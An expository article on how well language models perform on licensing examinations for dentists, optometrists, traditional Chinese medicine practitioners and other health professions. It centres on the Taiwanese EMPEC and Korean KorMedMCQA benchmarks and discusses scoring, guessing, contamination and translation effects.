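# How far language models can be trusted in dentistry, optometry, traditional Chinese medicine and other specialist health professions

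## What it means to test a model on a health profession

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers usually judge the medical knowledge of these models with examinations written for physicians. But people also ask them about toothache, contact lenses and herbal remedies, which belong to professions with their own training and examinations. A good result on a physicians' examination is therefore weak evidence of how well a model knows these other subjects.

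Physicians are one of many groups of licensed health workers. In *EMPEC*, a study of Taiwan's examinations for twenty professions, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out that the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations lists medical doctors alongside ten other groups. IHE's *Occupational Data for Health (ODH)*, a standard for exchanging health records, includes an extract from the classification that gives dentists, optometrists and practitioners of traditional medicine separate codes outside the doctors' group.

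### Dentists, optometrists and practitioners of Chinese medicine

Dentists prevent, diagnose and treat disease of the teeth, gums and jaws. Much of the work is manual, but they also read X-rays, plan treatment over months or years, and prescribe painkillers and antibiotics.

Optometrists test eyesight, prescribe glasses and contact lenses, and detect and manage eye disease. The World Council of Optometry's *WCO’s Concept of Optometry* also includes rehabilitation for people with impaired vision. Optometrists are easy to confuse with ophthalmologists, but ophthalmologists hold a medical degree and optometrists do not, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Eye Doctors*. Ophthalmologists also operate on the eye. Orthoptists are allied health professionals who deal with problems of eye movement, according to NHS Wales.

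Practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) examine a patient by looking (above all at the tongue), listening and smelling, asking questions, and feeling the pulse. They sum up the findings as a "pattern" and choose treatment to match it. The most common treatments are herbal medicine and acupuncture, according to an archived fact sheet from NCCAM, then the US government's centre for complementary medicine.

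People entering such professions often have to pass a licensing examination before they can practise. Taiwan's optometrists must pass one before they may test anyone's eyes, and the Taipei Times (2024) reported that only 22.66% of candidates passed in 2023. Those who pass still have to train and gain practical experience.

### From examination paper to benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Licensing examinations suit this purpose well because experts wrote the questions and an answer key already exists. Turning an examination into a benchmark takes several steps, and each one affects what the final score means.

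Researchers first collect past exam questions. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) collected online 96,161 questions from China's national medical licensing examination. They removed duplicates and every question that depended on a picture or a table, which left 68,119. Luo and colleagues started with exam papers that Taiwan's government publishes. They also removed image questions and near-duplicates, and cut subjects they considered irrelevant to health or valid only locally, such as Chinese literature and pharmacy regulations. When several questions shared one case description, they copied the description into each question.

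These deletions matter more for some professions than for others. Dentists read X-rays every day and optometrists examine images of the retina, so a text-only version of their examinations omits much of the job. Liu and colleagues warn that the exclusion may have unbalanced the remaining questions. The loss of questions on local regulations is less obvious, but a practitioner who did not know those regulations would soon get into trouble.

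The model then receives a prompt containing the question, its lettered options, and usually an instruction on how to answer. One program searches the model's reply for the chosen letter, and a second compares that letter with the answer key. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly.

Some examinations include questions with several correct options. These are usually scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the model selects every correct option and no wrong one. If the correct options are A, C and D, an answer of A and C earns nothing. Five options allow 31 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time. That fits the 3.1% that Liu and colleagues report for random guessing, although only 2,169 of their questions had more than one correct option.

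The same procedure works for any model that accepts a prompt. Studies mostly distinguish frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date, from open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download and run on their own machines. A clinic can use an open-weight model without sending patient data to an outside company, so its scores matter in practice even when they are lower than a frontier model's.

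### Marks lost and gained through the format

If the right answer is B, the model may write a sound paragraph describing the treatment in option B without naming the letter. The search program then finds nothing, and under the usual rule the answer counts as wrong for a reason unrelated to dentistry or optometry.

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed in early trials of *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, that models were losing marks on questions they had answered correctly. Small models and models with extra medical training had this problem most often, but even GPT-5.1, a frontier model of late 2025, sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. The team therefore used a more tolerant grader, which accepts the option's letter, its exact text, or both. It ignores differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, and is designed to allow for negation,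 so that a reply rejecting B is not marked as choosing B.

A score below the guessing rate is a warning sign that something besides ignorance lowered it. In Luo and colleagues' test, where every question had four options, random guessing scored 24.96%, while HuatuoGPT2-13B, a Chinese model with special medical training, scored 17.81%. A model that knew nothing but always named a letter would have done better. Luo and colleagues attributed part of the result to replies that wandered off the question or never reached a conclusion. Their limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) per reply may also have lowered the score, since a model that reasons at length can run out of room before it names an option. In the CMExam study, one early open-weight model, LLaMA, scored 0.4%, and another, DoctorGLM, could not return answer options at all, so Liu and colleagues left its accuracy blank.

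Language can make failures to extract answers much more common. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) gave models the same formatting instruction for Korean and English questions. The grading program failed to extract an answer from 97.99% of the Korean replies of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, against 13.33% of its English ones. The researchers deliberately counted these failures as wrong because they considered following instructions in the user's language part of the ability under test. That is fair for judging a product, but the resulting accuracy figure mixes instruction-following with knowledge, so it is a poor measure of whether a model knows Korean dentistry.

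Scoring errors caused by answer format probably no longer matter much for strong models on plain multiple choice. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark with images, found a valid option in 99.33% of replies from proprietary models on average and in 95.07% of those from open-weight models, with one outlier, Llama-4-Maverick, at 77.14%. Longer written answers are more prone to these errors. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which used linguistics puzzles, compared answers with the key by position, so one missing line could cause a whole series of correct items to be marked wrong. Better parsing alone raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

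The multiple-choice format can also inflate a model's score, because the model can eliminate options or work backwards from them. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gave models the same problems with and without options, and accuracy fell by 12 to 39 points when they had to compute the answer. Calculation is a special case, and the version without options also required a working computer program, so these figures should not be applied to dental scores. Still, patients describe symptoms such as a sore jaw without offering a list of possible answers. Warner and colleagues found that the order of the options also influenced the answers, particularly those of smaller models.

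### Reading the score

A benchmark that covers several professions needs some way of combining them, and the choice can change the picture. The micro average divides all correct answers by all questions, so professions with more questions count for more. The macro average is the mean of the professions' scores, each counted equally. With invented numbers:

| Profession | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
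|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| Dentists | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Optometrists | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The micro average here is 840 out of 1,000, or 84%. The macro average is (90 + 70 + 50) / 3, or 70%. If the model knew no optometry and got 25 of the optometry questions right by guessing, the micro average would still be 81.5%. Neither average is much use to an optometrist's patient, who needs a profession-level breakdown, meaning separate results for each profession.

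Older Chinese benchmarks covered few health professions. Luo and colleagues counted five in CMExam and four in CMB, a similar collection, while others covered only physicians. Still, results were uneven when Liu and colleagues sorted CMExam's questions by discipline. GPT-4, the best model they tested in 2023, answered 61.6% of questions correctly overall, but its accuracy was 67.9% in clinical medicine, 59.5% in dentistry, 53.5% in TCM and 45.4% in traditional Chinese pharmacy.

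Any such score rests on a limited number of questions, and another set from the same examination would have given a slightly different one. A confidence interval gives the range of true scores compatible with the observed score. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, gives two examples at the usual 95% level. A score of 60% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, has an interval of 58.6% to 61.3%. A score of 69.67% on MedAgentBench, a smaller test, has an interval of 64.2% to 74.6%. Professions with few questions have wide intervals, so small differences between their scores are hard to interpret.

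A model's percentage also needs to be compared with a human reference, which is the score of examinees or licensed practitioners on the same material. It matters which people supplied that reference. For CMExam, people who had answered the questions had a recorded accuracy of 71.6%, ten points above GPT-4's. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark of TCM questions, used the majority vote of licensed practitioners, which is not the same as a typical practitioner's score. Beating the average examinee may mean little where most examinees fail, as in Taiwanese optometry.

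Another problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Past exam papers are public, often with the answers, so a model may reproduce an answer from its training data without being able to handle a new question on the same point. The most direct check is to use exams held after the model's training data ends. Luo and colleagues set aside 3,497 questions from 2024 for this purpose.

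Open-ended questions avoid the lettered options but are harder to mark. Human graders are slow and expensive. Counting the words that an answer shares with a reference text is quick but can be badly misleading. On one such measure in the CMExam study, GPT-4's explanations scored 0.17, while those of Vicuna, which had answered 5% of the questions correctly, scored 20.15. Liu and colleagues judged GPT-4's explanations reasonable but short. Many recent studies therefore use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's written answers. Warner and colleagues used two judges for almost every open-ended task to reduce the effect of either one's biases. They also noticed that some newer models can correct poor reference answers, which is welcome but means that the judge is no longer marking against the reference.

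### What trust would require

Someone who relies on a model for advice about teeth or herbs needs it to get the facts right, reason about a particular patient, avoid harmful advice and indicate when an answer is uncertain. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Multiple-choice accuracy mainly measures whether a model knows the material, and it measures this well if format failures and contamination are under control. Once format failures are ruled out, a low score in a profession is a strong reason for caution, because a model that cannot pick the right drug from a list is unlikely to do better without the list. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model can be trusted in that profession.

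Examinations test reasoning about patients through short case descriptions in which the author has already chosen the relevant facts, whereas in a consultation someone has to ask for them. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% when models had to obtain the information through conversation. Across their review, leading models scored 84–90% on knowledge tests modelled on the US physicians' examination and 45–69% on tests closer to practice. The tests differ too much in content and scoring for the gap between those ranges to measure the drop in performance, and the models date from August 2025 or earlier. It is still plausible that models do worse on tests closer to practice.

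An accuracy score barely measures harm, because it counts every error equally. A model loses the same one mark for confusing two names for the same tooth as for choosing a dangerous dose of local anaesthetic. A benchmark score can support claims about harmful advice only if the benchmark weights errors by their consequences or tests safety separately. Gong and colleagues put accuracy on safety assessments at only 40–50%, the lowest of the task types they compared.

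To signal uncertainty well, a model must be calibrated, meaning that its stated or measured confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. Ordinary examination scoring does not measure calibration and even rewards guessing, since a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Multiple-choice questions can still measure calibration if researchers record the model's confidence in each answer. Warner and colleagues include separate tests of how models handle uncertainty, MetaMedQA, which examines how well a model can judge its own knowledge, and SCT-Public, which examines clinical reasoning when the information is uncertain.

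## Taiwan's examinations for twenty professions: the EMPEC benchmark

EMPEC (Examinations for Medical Personnel in Chinese), which covers twenty professions, supplied the first broad evidence that a model's knowledge can differ greatly from one profession to another. Luo and colleagues published it at a conference in 2025, but its scores had already appeared in June 2024 in an earlier version of the paper, *Are Large Language Models True Healthcare Jacks-of-All-Trades?* by Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2024). The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the percentages below are out of date. The differences between professions deserve more attention than any one score.

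### What went into the test

Luo and colleagues removed questions with images or tables, questions about local regulations, and similar items. This left 157,803 questions in 124 subjects, from examinations held between 2011 and 2024. Each question has a single correct answer. They do not report how many questions they removed from each profession, so readers cannot tell from the paper what share of the dentistry or optometry questions was lost because they used images.

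The number of questions varies widely by profession. TCM practitioners have the most, 11,954, and dentists have slightly more than physicians (11,468 against 11,366). Optometrists have only 1,538, because Taiwan introduced their national examination recently, and public health specialists have 337. The optometry papers cover general optometry, low vision, the anatomy and physiology of the eye together with ethics, contact lenses and dispensing, and visual optics. The dental papers are numbered one to six. Luo and colleagues give no scores by subject, so a low dental score could come from gum disease, orthodontics or any other subject. They also list a pharmacy paper under TCM and a clinical psychology paper under physicians, which look like labelling errors affecting an unknown number of questions.

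The EMPEC test has 8,000 questions, drawn by stratified sampling. Each profession has the same share of the test as of the whole collection, so professions with few questions in the collection also have few in the test. Ten further questions per profession form a small validation set, and the remaining 149,603 are for training. The published percentages fit a test with 576 questions for dentists, 607 for TCM practitioners, 197 for dental technicians and 78 for optometrists. One answer changes an optometry score by 1.3 points. Public health specialists have 17 questions, so one answer changes their score by almost six points. The confidence intervals for both professions are therefore wide.

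Each model received the questions without worked examples. The open-weight models always produced the most probable next token, so that a second run would give the same answer. Luo and colleagues marked a model wrong when its reply named no option, as is usual, and also when a provider's content filter blocked the question.

### Scores by profession

The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of the models for twelve of the twenty professions. Of the three, GPT-4 (the January 2024 "turbo" version) was the frontier model. Qwen1.5-70B (from the Chinese company Alibaba) and Llama-3-70B (from Meta) were the best open-weight models in the test.

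| Profession | Questions in EMPEC | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5-70B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 11,366 | 89.90 | 72.30 | 83.62 |
| Clinical psychologist | 4,923 | 87.65 | 77.29 | 72.11 |
| Midwife | 5,642 | 85.31 | 69.23 | 72.73 |
| Medical laboratory scientist | 11,938 | 85.17 | 68.86 | 76.77 |
| Nurse | 10,066 | 82.75 | 77.65 | 70.20 |
| Pharmacist | 9,767 | 75.86 | 60.36 | 72.03 |
| Physical therapist | 11,698 | 70.25 | 52.61 | 60.67 |
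| Dentist | 11,468 | 69.27 | 53.30 | 57.47 |
| Speech therapist | 4,973 | 69.05 | 54.76 | 52.38 |
| Optometrist | 1,538 | 64.10 | 51.28 | 52.56 |
| Dental technician | 3,885 | 59.39 | 58.88 | 46.70 |
| TCM practitioner | 11,954 | 50.08 | 63.26 | 44.81 |
| Micro average, all twenty | 157,803 | 75.35 | 63.24 | 64.46 |
| Macro average, all twenty | | 75.25 | 63.17 | 63.02 |

GPT-4 got one in ten physician questions wrong, three in ten dental questions, more than a third of the optometry questions and half of the TCM questions. Its scores vary widely by profession, but its micro and macro averages are almost identical because the high and low scores happen to cancel out under both methods. Its overall score of 75% is 25 points higher than its TCM score.

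Guessing inflates the low scores. Suppose a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks one of the four options at random for the rest. Its expected accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. On that assumption, GPT-4 answered about 87% of the physician questions without guessing, 59% of the dental ones, 52% in optometry, 46% in dental technology and 33% in TCM. These figures are rough, because models can often rule out one or two options even when they can't identify the answer. But they show that a model scoring 50% on such a test can answer far fewer than half the questions without guessing.

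The two open-weight models were weak in different subjects. Llama-3-70B trailed GPT-4 by about six points on physician questions but by almost twelve in dentistry. Qwen1.5-70B did as well in TCM as it did on average (63.26%), and its lowest score was in optometry. In dental technology it answered 116 of 197 questions correctly, one fewer than GPT-4.

Luo and colleagues write that GPT-4 led in nineteen professions and came second to Qwen1.5-70B in TCM, but their results put it fourth in TCM. It was also behind Yi-34B, another Chinese open-weight model, which scored 55.85%, and a small Qwen model they had trained on exam questions, which scored 54.53%. InternLM2, a Chinese model with only seven billion parameters, scored 49.59% in TCM, about the same as GPT-4, although it was 21 points behind overall. The best overall score would therefore have been a poor guide for a clinic choosing a model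 to answer questions about herbs.

### Which professions were weak, and were they the rare ones?

To find out which professions were hard for models in general, Luo and colleagues ranked the twenty professions by each model's accuracy, then combined the rankings across all the models. Clinical psychologists, physicians and nurses ranked highest, while dental technicians, speech therapists, optometrists, dentists and TCM practitioners ranked lowest.

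Ranking helps here because it shows that GPT-4's 69% in dentistry and Llama-3-70B's 57% are both low for the model concerned, though the scores are far apart. But it counts every model equally, including those that barely managed to answer. HuatuoGPT2-13B, which scored below the guessing rate overall, did best on public health specialists, with seven right answers out of 17, and the order of professions for such a model is mostly noise. Luo and colleagues do not explain how they combined the ranks or whether they left such models out. A combined ranking also hides exceptions such as Qwen1.5-70B, for which TCM ranked eighth of the twenty.

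The EMPEC paper describes the professions on which models did poorly as "rarer specialities", on the assumption that the models' training data contains less material about them. The paper did not measure this. "Rare" is a poor description of the professions themselves, and public familiarity with a profession is a poor guide to how well a model will do on its examination. Dentistry came sixteenth of the twenty, although almost everyone has dealt with a dentist. Clinical psychologists, midwives and medical laboratory scientists are hardly more familiar to the public, yet GPT-4 scored above 85% on all three and did better on them than on nursing.

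The examinations may also differ in difficulty. Different examiners set the physicians' and optometrists' papers and had no reason to make them equally hard, and EMPEC contains no scores from human candidates that would show whether they are. In optometry, fewer than a quarter of candidates passed in 2023, so GPT-4's 64% may compare quite well with their scores. Part of any gap in the table could therefore be due to differences in the papers' difficulty.

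### Questions the models could not have seen

To check for contamination, Luo and colleagues tested five models on the 3,497 questions they had set aside from 2024 examinations. GPT-4's training data ended in December 2023, and the other four models (GPT-3.5, Yi-34B, Baichuan2-13B and Mistral-7B) were no more recent. Only nine professions had held a 2024 examination when the researchers collected the questions, and optometrists and dental technicians were not among them.

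GPT-4 scored 75.12% on the new questions, compared with 74.54% for the same nine professions in the main test. The next table compares its results on the 2024 papers with those in the main test and in an English translation.

| Profession | Main test | 2024 papers | Main test in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 89.90 | 85.74 | 90.77 |
| Dentist | 69.27 | 67.22 | 74.13 |
| Optometrist | 64.10 | no paper yet | 65.38 |
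| Dental technician | 59.39 | no paper yet | 68.02 |
| TCM practitioner | 50.08 | 57.05 | 51.57 |

On the whole, scores did not fall on the new papers, although they should have if memorised answers had raised the original scores. GPT-3.5 and Yi-34B lost one or two points and Mistral gained half a point. This is good evidence that contamination does not explain the gap between physicians and dentists, which was 21 points in the main test and 19 on the new papers. It is weaker evidence of the exact size of the gaps. The gap between physicians and TCM practitioners shrank from 40 points to 29, because GPT-4 lost four points on the physicians' paper and gained seven on the TCM paper. The new questions may also overlap with the main test, which includes some questions from 2024.

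The Chinese models' lead in TCM is uncertain. Yi-34B had beaten GPT-4 by almost six points there, but on the 2024 questions it fell to 50.65% while GPT-4 rose to 57.05%. Qwen1.5-70B, which had the largest lead, was not among the five models tested on those questions, so its score of 63.26% could reflect knowledge of TCM, familiarity with old exam questions, or both.

### The same questions in English and in simplified Chinese

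Most large models learn mainly from English text, so a low score on a Taiwanese exam could reflect trouble with Chinese. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate the test into English and tested nine models on the translation. GPT-4's overall score rose only from 75.35% to 77.10%. It gained almost five percentage points in dentistry and almost nine in dental technology, but only one and a half in TCM, and in optometry it answered just one more question correctly.

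Some of GPT-4's apparent weakness in dentistry thus came from the questions being in Chinese. Translating them narrowed the gap between its physician and dentist scores from about 21 points to 17, and the gap for dental technicians from about 31 to 23. These changes may slightly overstate the effect of language, because GPT-4 already scored 90% on physician questions and had little room to improve there. Most of the dental gap remained after translation, as did nearly all of the TCM gap.

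Other models' scores changed much more. Mistral-7B, which was trained mainly on English, went from 37.44% to 49.70%, while the Chinese Qwen1.5-7B dropped from 50.79% to 41.08%. An EMPEC score therefore applies to a model in a particular language, and a dentist in London could not assume that the Chinese results hold in English. Qwen1.5-7B's optometry score rose by nine points even though its overall score fell by almost ten, but with only 78 optometry questions, such reversals probably mean very little.

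Luo and colleagues write that the models still struggled in English with dietetics, audiology, optometry and veterinary medicine. The claim about veterinary medicine is wrong for GPT-4, which scored 81.23% on those questions, well above its average.

The quality of the translation is hard to judge because the paper gives two incompatible accounts of how it was checked. According to the main text, domain experts carefully reviewed a sample. An appendix specifies that one doctoral-level medical student, a native speaker of Chinese, read 800 of the 8,000 questions and found no errors. The limitations section, however, states that the translation had no "further examination of experts". The most charitable explanation is that this section was not updated after the review was added. Even so, one medical student's review is weak evidence that questions on dental technology or classical Chinese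 medicine were translated correctly.

Mistranslation is most likely in TCM, because many of its terms are also used in modern medicine with a different meaning. Tseng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT-4 on Taiwanese Traditional Chinese Medicine Licensing Examinations*, found that GPT-4 sometimes treated the TCM term for "liver" as the physical organ. It also interpreted a term for a broad group of malaria-like symptoms as malaria. If GPT-4 made the same mistakes when it translated EMPEC, some of the English questions had a different meaning from the originals, which could partly explain the lack of a gain in TCM.

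The models scored about the same after Luo and colleagues used a standard program to convert the questions from Taiwan's traditional characters to mainland China's simplified ones. GPT-4, Yi and the ordinary Qwen models scored slightly lower, while others, including Llama 3, scored slightly higher. The Chinese models' good TCM results therefore do not depend on which characters the questions use.

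### Medical training and exam training

One would expect a model with extra medical training to do well on medical examinations. Most of those in EMPEC did worse than comparable general models:

| Model with medical training | Accuracy | General counterpart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT2-34B | 37.45 | Yi-34B | 62.29 |
| HuatuoGPT2-13B | 17.81 | Baichuan2-13B | 47.20 |
| MMedLM2-7B | 52.08 | InternLM2-7B | 54.50 |
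| MedGPT | 26.08 | Ziya-LLaMA | 24.51 |
| BioMistral-7B | 18.25 | Mistral-7B | 37.44 |

Luo and colleagues attribute part of this to models losing their ability to follow instructions, as in HuatuoGPT2's wandering replies. They also suspect that medical training overfitted some models to particular tests, since HuatuoGPT2-13B had reportedly beaten GPT-3.5 by more than 20% on two other Chinese medical benchmarks. Both explanations are possible, but the answer format is the first thing to suspect when a model scores below the guessing rate.

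The English results support that view. BioMistral, whose extra training came from a large archive of biomedical papers, scored 18.25% on the Chinese questions and 48.96% on the English ones, less than a point behind Mistral. It can hardly have lacked the medical knowledge in one language and possessed it in the other to that extent. MMedLM2 even beat its general counterpart in English, by 54.15% to 45.06%. The finding that medical training does not help is therefore less general than Luo and colleagues suggest. In Chinese, and with their way of extracting answers, it mostly did not help. (Their text also gives MMedLM2 an accuracy of 45% and places it behind Yi-6B and Qwen1.5-7B, while their table has it at 52.08% and ahead of both.)

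Training on examination questions worked much better. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-7B for three passes through the 149,603 questions they had set aside, raising its accuracy from 50.79% to 60.84%. This small model, which needs far less computing power to run, came within two and a half points of Qwen1.5-70B. The gains were again uneven, at 18 points on speech therapy, 15 on TCM, 10 on physician questions and 7 on dentistry. Its TCM score overtook GPT-4's, but its dental score fell further behind its physician score.

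The training questions came from the same examinations and years as the test questions, so the results do not show that a few thousand past questions per profession would close most gaps. Removing near-duplicates leaves in differently worded questions about the same point, and examiners return to their favourite points. The model may also have learned how Taiwanese examiners phrase wrong options. Luo and colleagues did not include the trained model in their check on 2024 papers, and such a check would have shown little unless they had first removed that year's questions from the training data. The experiment does show that a seven-billion-parameter model can learn a good deal more of this material, but not whether it would then give a patient better advice about a herb.

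### How a TCM doctor would have done

EMPEC has no human scores for comparison, but other researchers have supplied some for TCM. Tseng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first TCM licensing examination of 2022, which has 480 questions, and left out four with images. Their version of GPT-4, older than the one Luo and colleagues used, got 43.9% right. The pass mark is an average of 60. Two resident doctors of Chinese medicine took the same papers without preparing and scored 70.0% and 78.4%.

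The two people who took the TCM paper passed comfortably, while GPT-4 failed it by a wide margin. This makes it hard to blame the model's low score on an unreasonable examination, though two people are a very small sample and both already held a licence. EMPEC has no such comparison for dentistry or optometry, so the difficulty of those papers could still explain the model's low scores there.

Tseng and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to explain each option and then worked out which answer its explanation supported. Judged this way, it did slightly worse, at about 40%. By one reviewer's count, 69 of its 209 correct answers, or a third, came with an incorrect explanation. The researchers attributed 263 errors to a misunderstanding of TCM concepts and only 27 to misreading the question or applying a principle wrongly. The 263 make up 91% of the errors; the 55.3% that the researchers report is their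 share of all the questions. For this profession at least, the low score came mostly from missing or mistaken knowledge.

### What newer models have changed

No one appears to have published a rerun of EMPEC on newer models. The closest substitutes are studies of single professions, most of them on traditional Chinese medicine.

*GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and GPT-4o Performance* (2025) tested the three OpenAI models on 960 questions from the first stage of Taiwan's TCM examination, taken from six sittings between 2021 and 2024. GPT-4 scored 44.17%, close to the result of Tseng and colleagues. GPT-4o scored 62.29%, just enough to pass, but only because its 74.38% on the herbs and formulas paper made up for 50.21% on the paper covering the history, basic theory and classical texts of Chinese medicine. Most of the questions were public before GPT-4o was released in May 2024, so contamination may have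 raised its score.

The advantage of Chinese models in TCM seems to have lasted. In *TCM-Eval* (2025), a newer benchmark, GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 both scored below Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. *Performance of Large Language Models in a National Medical Licensing Examination* compared three models from the second half of 2025 on mainland China's TCM examinations of 2023 and 2024, using 600 questions from each year. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, came first with about 87% in both years, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro and then OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The 87% can't be compared directly with EMPEC's scores because the mainland examination is different from Taiwan's, and the questions were old enough that all three models could have seen them in training. But as in EMPEC, a Chinese model scored higher than a generally stronger American one.

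There is less evidence for dentistry. *Performance of ChatGPT in answering the oral pathology questions of various types* (Wu, Tso and Chiang, 2025) tested models on 280 questions about diseases of the mouth from Taiwan's dental examinations. GPT-4 answered 79.6% correctly, and GPT-4o between 88.6% and 90.0%, depending on the set-up. On questions with images or case descriptions, the differences between the models were not statistically significant. Oral pathology is the part of dentistry closest to general medicine, and GPT-4 scored ten percentage points higher on it than on EMPEC's dentistry questions as a whole. GPT-4o would therefore probably score below 90% on the full dental examination.

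It would be easy to assemble a better optometry test than EMPEC's 78 questions. EMPEC's collection has 1,538 optometry questions, and TMMLU+, a general Taiwanese benchmark described in *An Improved Traditional Chinese Evaluation Suite for Foundation Model* (2024), has 1,027, though the two sets may overlap.

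## Korea's examinations: dentists, herbal pharmacists and doctors of Korean medicine

Korea's examinations provide human scores in dentistry, which EMPEC lacks. Kweon, Choi and colleagues (2024) collected 7,469 questions for *KorMedMCQA* from the licensing examinations for physicians (2,489), nurses (1,751), pharmacists (1,817) and dentists (1,412). They tested 59 models on the most recent examinations and compared the results with the average scores of real examinees.

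Every question has five options, so blind guessing scores 20%. The team left out about 100 questions with several correct answers and nearly 1,000 that needed a picture or a video. Leaving out image questions removed little from Korea's multiple-choice dental exams, because fewer than 5% of their questions use images, according to *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of image questions from the physicians' examination. These dental exams therefore hardly test the reading of X-rays. Unlike EMPEC, KorMedMCQA includes questions on national health law.

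The test consists of the exam papers from 2022 to 2024, with 435 questions for physicians, 878 for nurses, 885 for pharmacists and 811 for dentists. Each prompt began with five solved questions from 2021, which showed the model how to set out its answer.

### Models beside real examinees

The table gives the percentage accuracy of nine of the models. The last four are open-weight. The final column is the physicians' score minus the dental score.

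| | Physician | Nurse | Pharmacist | Dentist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average examinee | 79.66 | 79.90 | 71.86 | 78.23 | 1.43 |
| o1-preview | 92.41 | 95.10 | 94.24 | 88.66 | 3.75 |
| o1-mini | 88.28 | 85.88 | 87.68 | 69.91 | 18.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.05 | 92.14 | 91.41 | 74.23 | 13.82 |
| GPT-4o | 85.98 | 91.46 | 85.99 | 78.67 | 7.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.31 | 88.27 | 80.34 | 70.28 | 9.03 |
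| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.24 | 87.47 | 82.71 | 66.21 | 11.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 66.67 | 81.21 | 73.90 | 63.01 | 3.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.16 | 55.92 | 48.14 | 41.68 | −3.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20.69 | 61.73 | 43.95 | 42.42 | −21.73 |

Dental candidates scored only 1.4 points lower on their examination than medical candidates did on theirs, so the two examinations were about equally hard for the people who had trained for them. Most of the better models, however, did much worse on the dental one. A harder examination is therefore a poor explanation for the models' lower dental scores, at least in Korea. The comparison is inexact because the examinees' averages come from official results, which probably include the image questions that the models did not have to answer.

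Only two of the 59 models beat the average dental candidate: o1-preview, and GPT-4o by less than half a point. Four beat the average medical candidate and 19 the average pharmacy candidate. (Kweon and colleagues write that five proprietary models and one open-weight model outperformed the average examinee overall. Their full results show seven and two.)

### The gap depends on the model

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller, cheaper o1-mini in the same month. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores were four points apart on the physicians' papers, but o1-mini was almost 19 points behind in dentistry. A user who knew only that o1-mini scored 88% on the physicians' papers would not have expected this gap. It may exist because a small model can learn to reason well but can store fewer facts, and dental examinations require many facts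 that are rare elsewhere.

The rough 95% confidence intervals for the gaps are 0.4 to 7 points for o1-preview and 14 to 23 points for o1-mini, so the two models clearly differ. The difference between o1-preview and GPT-4o is less certain.

A gap in percentage points also shrinks automatically as a model approaches full marks. GPT-4o got 14.0% of the physicians' questions and 21.3% of the dental questions wrong, while the newer o1-preview got 7.6% and 11.3% wrong. The gap in points halved, but both models still made errors about one and a half times as often in dentistry as in medicine.

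The gap was reversed in 21 of the 59 models, which scored higher on the dentists' papers than on the physicians'. Twenty of these were open-weight, and none reached 43% on the physicians' papers. Llama-3-8B's lead of 3.5 points is within the range of chance. Gemma-2-9B scored 62% on the nurses' papers but 21% on the physicians', and the smaller Gemma-2-2B scored 13% on the physicians', well below the guessing rate. Answers in the wrong format therefore probably account for much of the reversal, so it doesn't show that small models are good at dentistry. Every model that scored above 50% on the physicians' papers did worse on the dental ones.

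### Prompting for step-by-step reasoning

Kweon and colleagues also asked three models to reason step by step before answering. Professionals from each field wrote or checked worked solutions for the five examples in the prompt. All three models improved overall, but not always in dentistry:

| Model | Physician | Dentist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.05 → 92.18 | 74.23 → 84.59 | 13.82 → 7.59 |
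| GPT-4o | 85.98 → 89.89 | 78.67 → 79.78 | 7.31 → 10.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.31 → 84.83 | 70.28 → 67.82 | 9.03 → 17.01 |

Claude gained ten points in dentistry and overtook the average candidate. GPT-4o gained one point and Gemini lost more than two, so the gap widened for both.

The scoring could explain part of Gemini's loss in dentistry. The grading program looked for the last occurrence of the Korean word for "therefore" in each reply and accepted only a letter in brackets in the sentence after it. But the same program graded the other three professions, and Gemini gained two to seven points in each. Format failures would have to be unusually common in its dental answers to explain the drop.

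### What went wrong in 200 questions

A physician, a nurse, a pharmacist and a dentist each reviewed 50 questions that at least two of these three models had got wrong while reasoning step by step. They attributed 36% of the failures to missing clinical knowledge, 34% to missing knowledge of Korean health law and 24% to faulty clinical reasoning. The other 6% came from faults in the benchmark, such as a question about a heart tracing that was not available to the model.

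One dental question was about which muscle limits how far the front edge of a lower denture can extend on the lip side. The answer is the mentalis, a small muscle of the chin. GPT-4o and Gemini chose the muscle that encircles the mouth, which is better known and a plausible answer. A legal question was about who reimburses a hospital when an emergency patient leaves without paying. All three models correctly described a reimbursement scheme but named the wrong institution.

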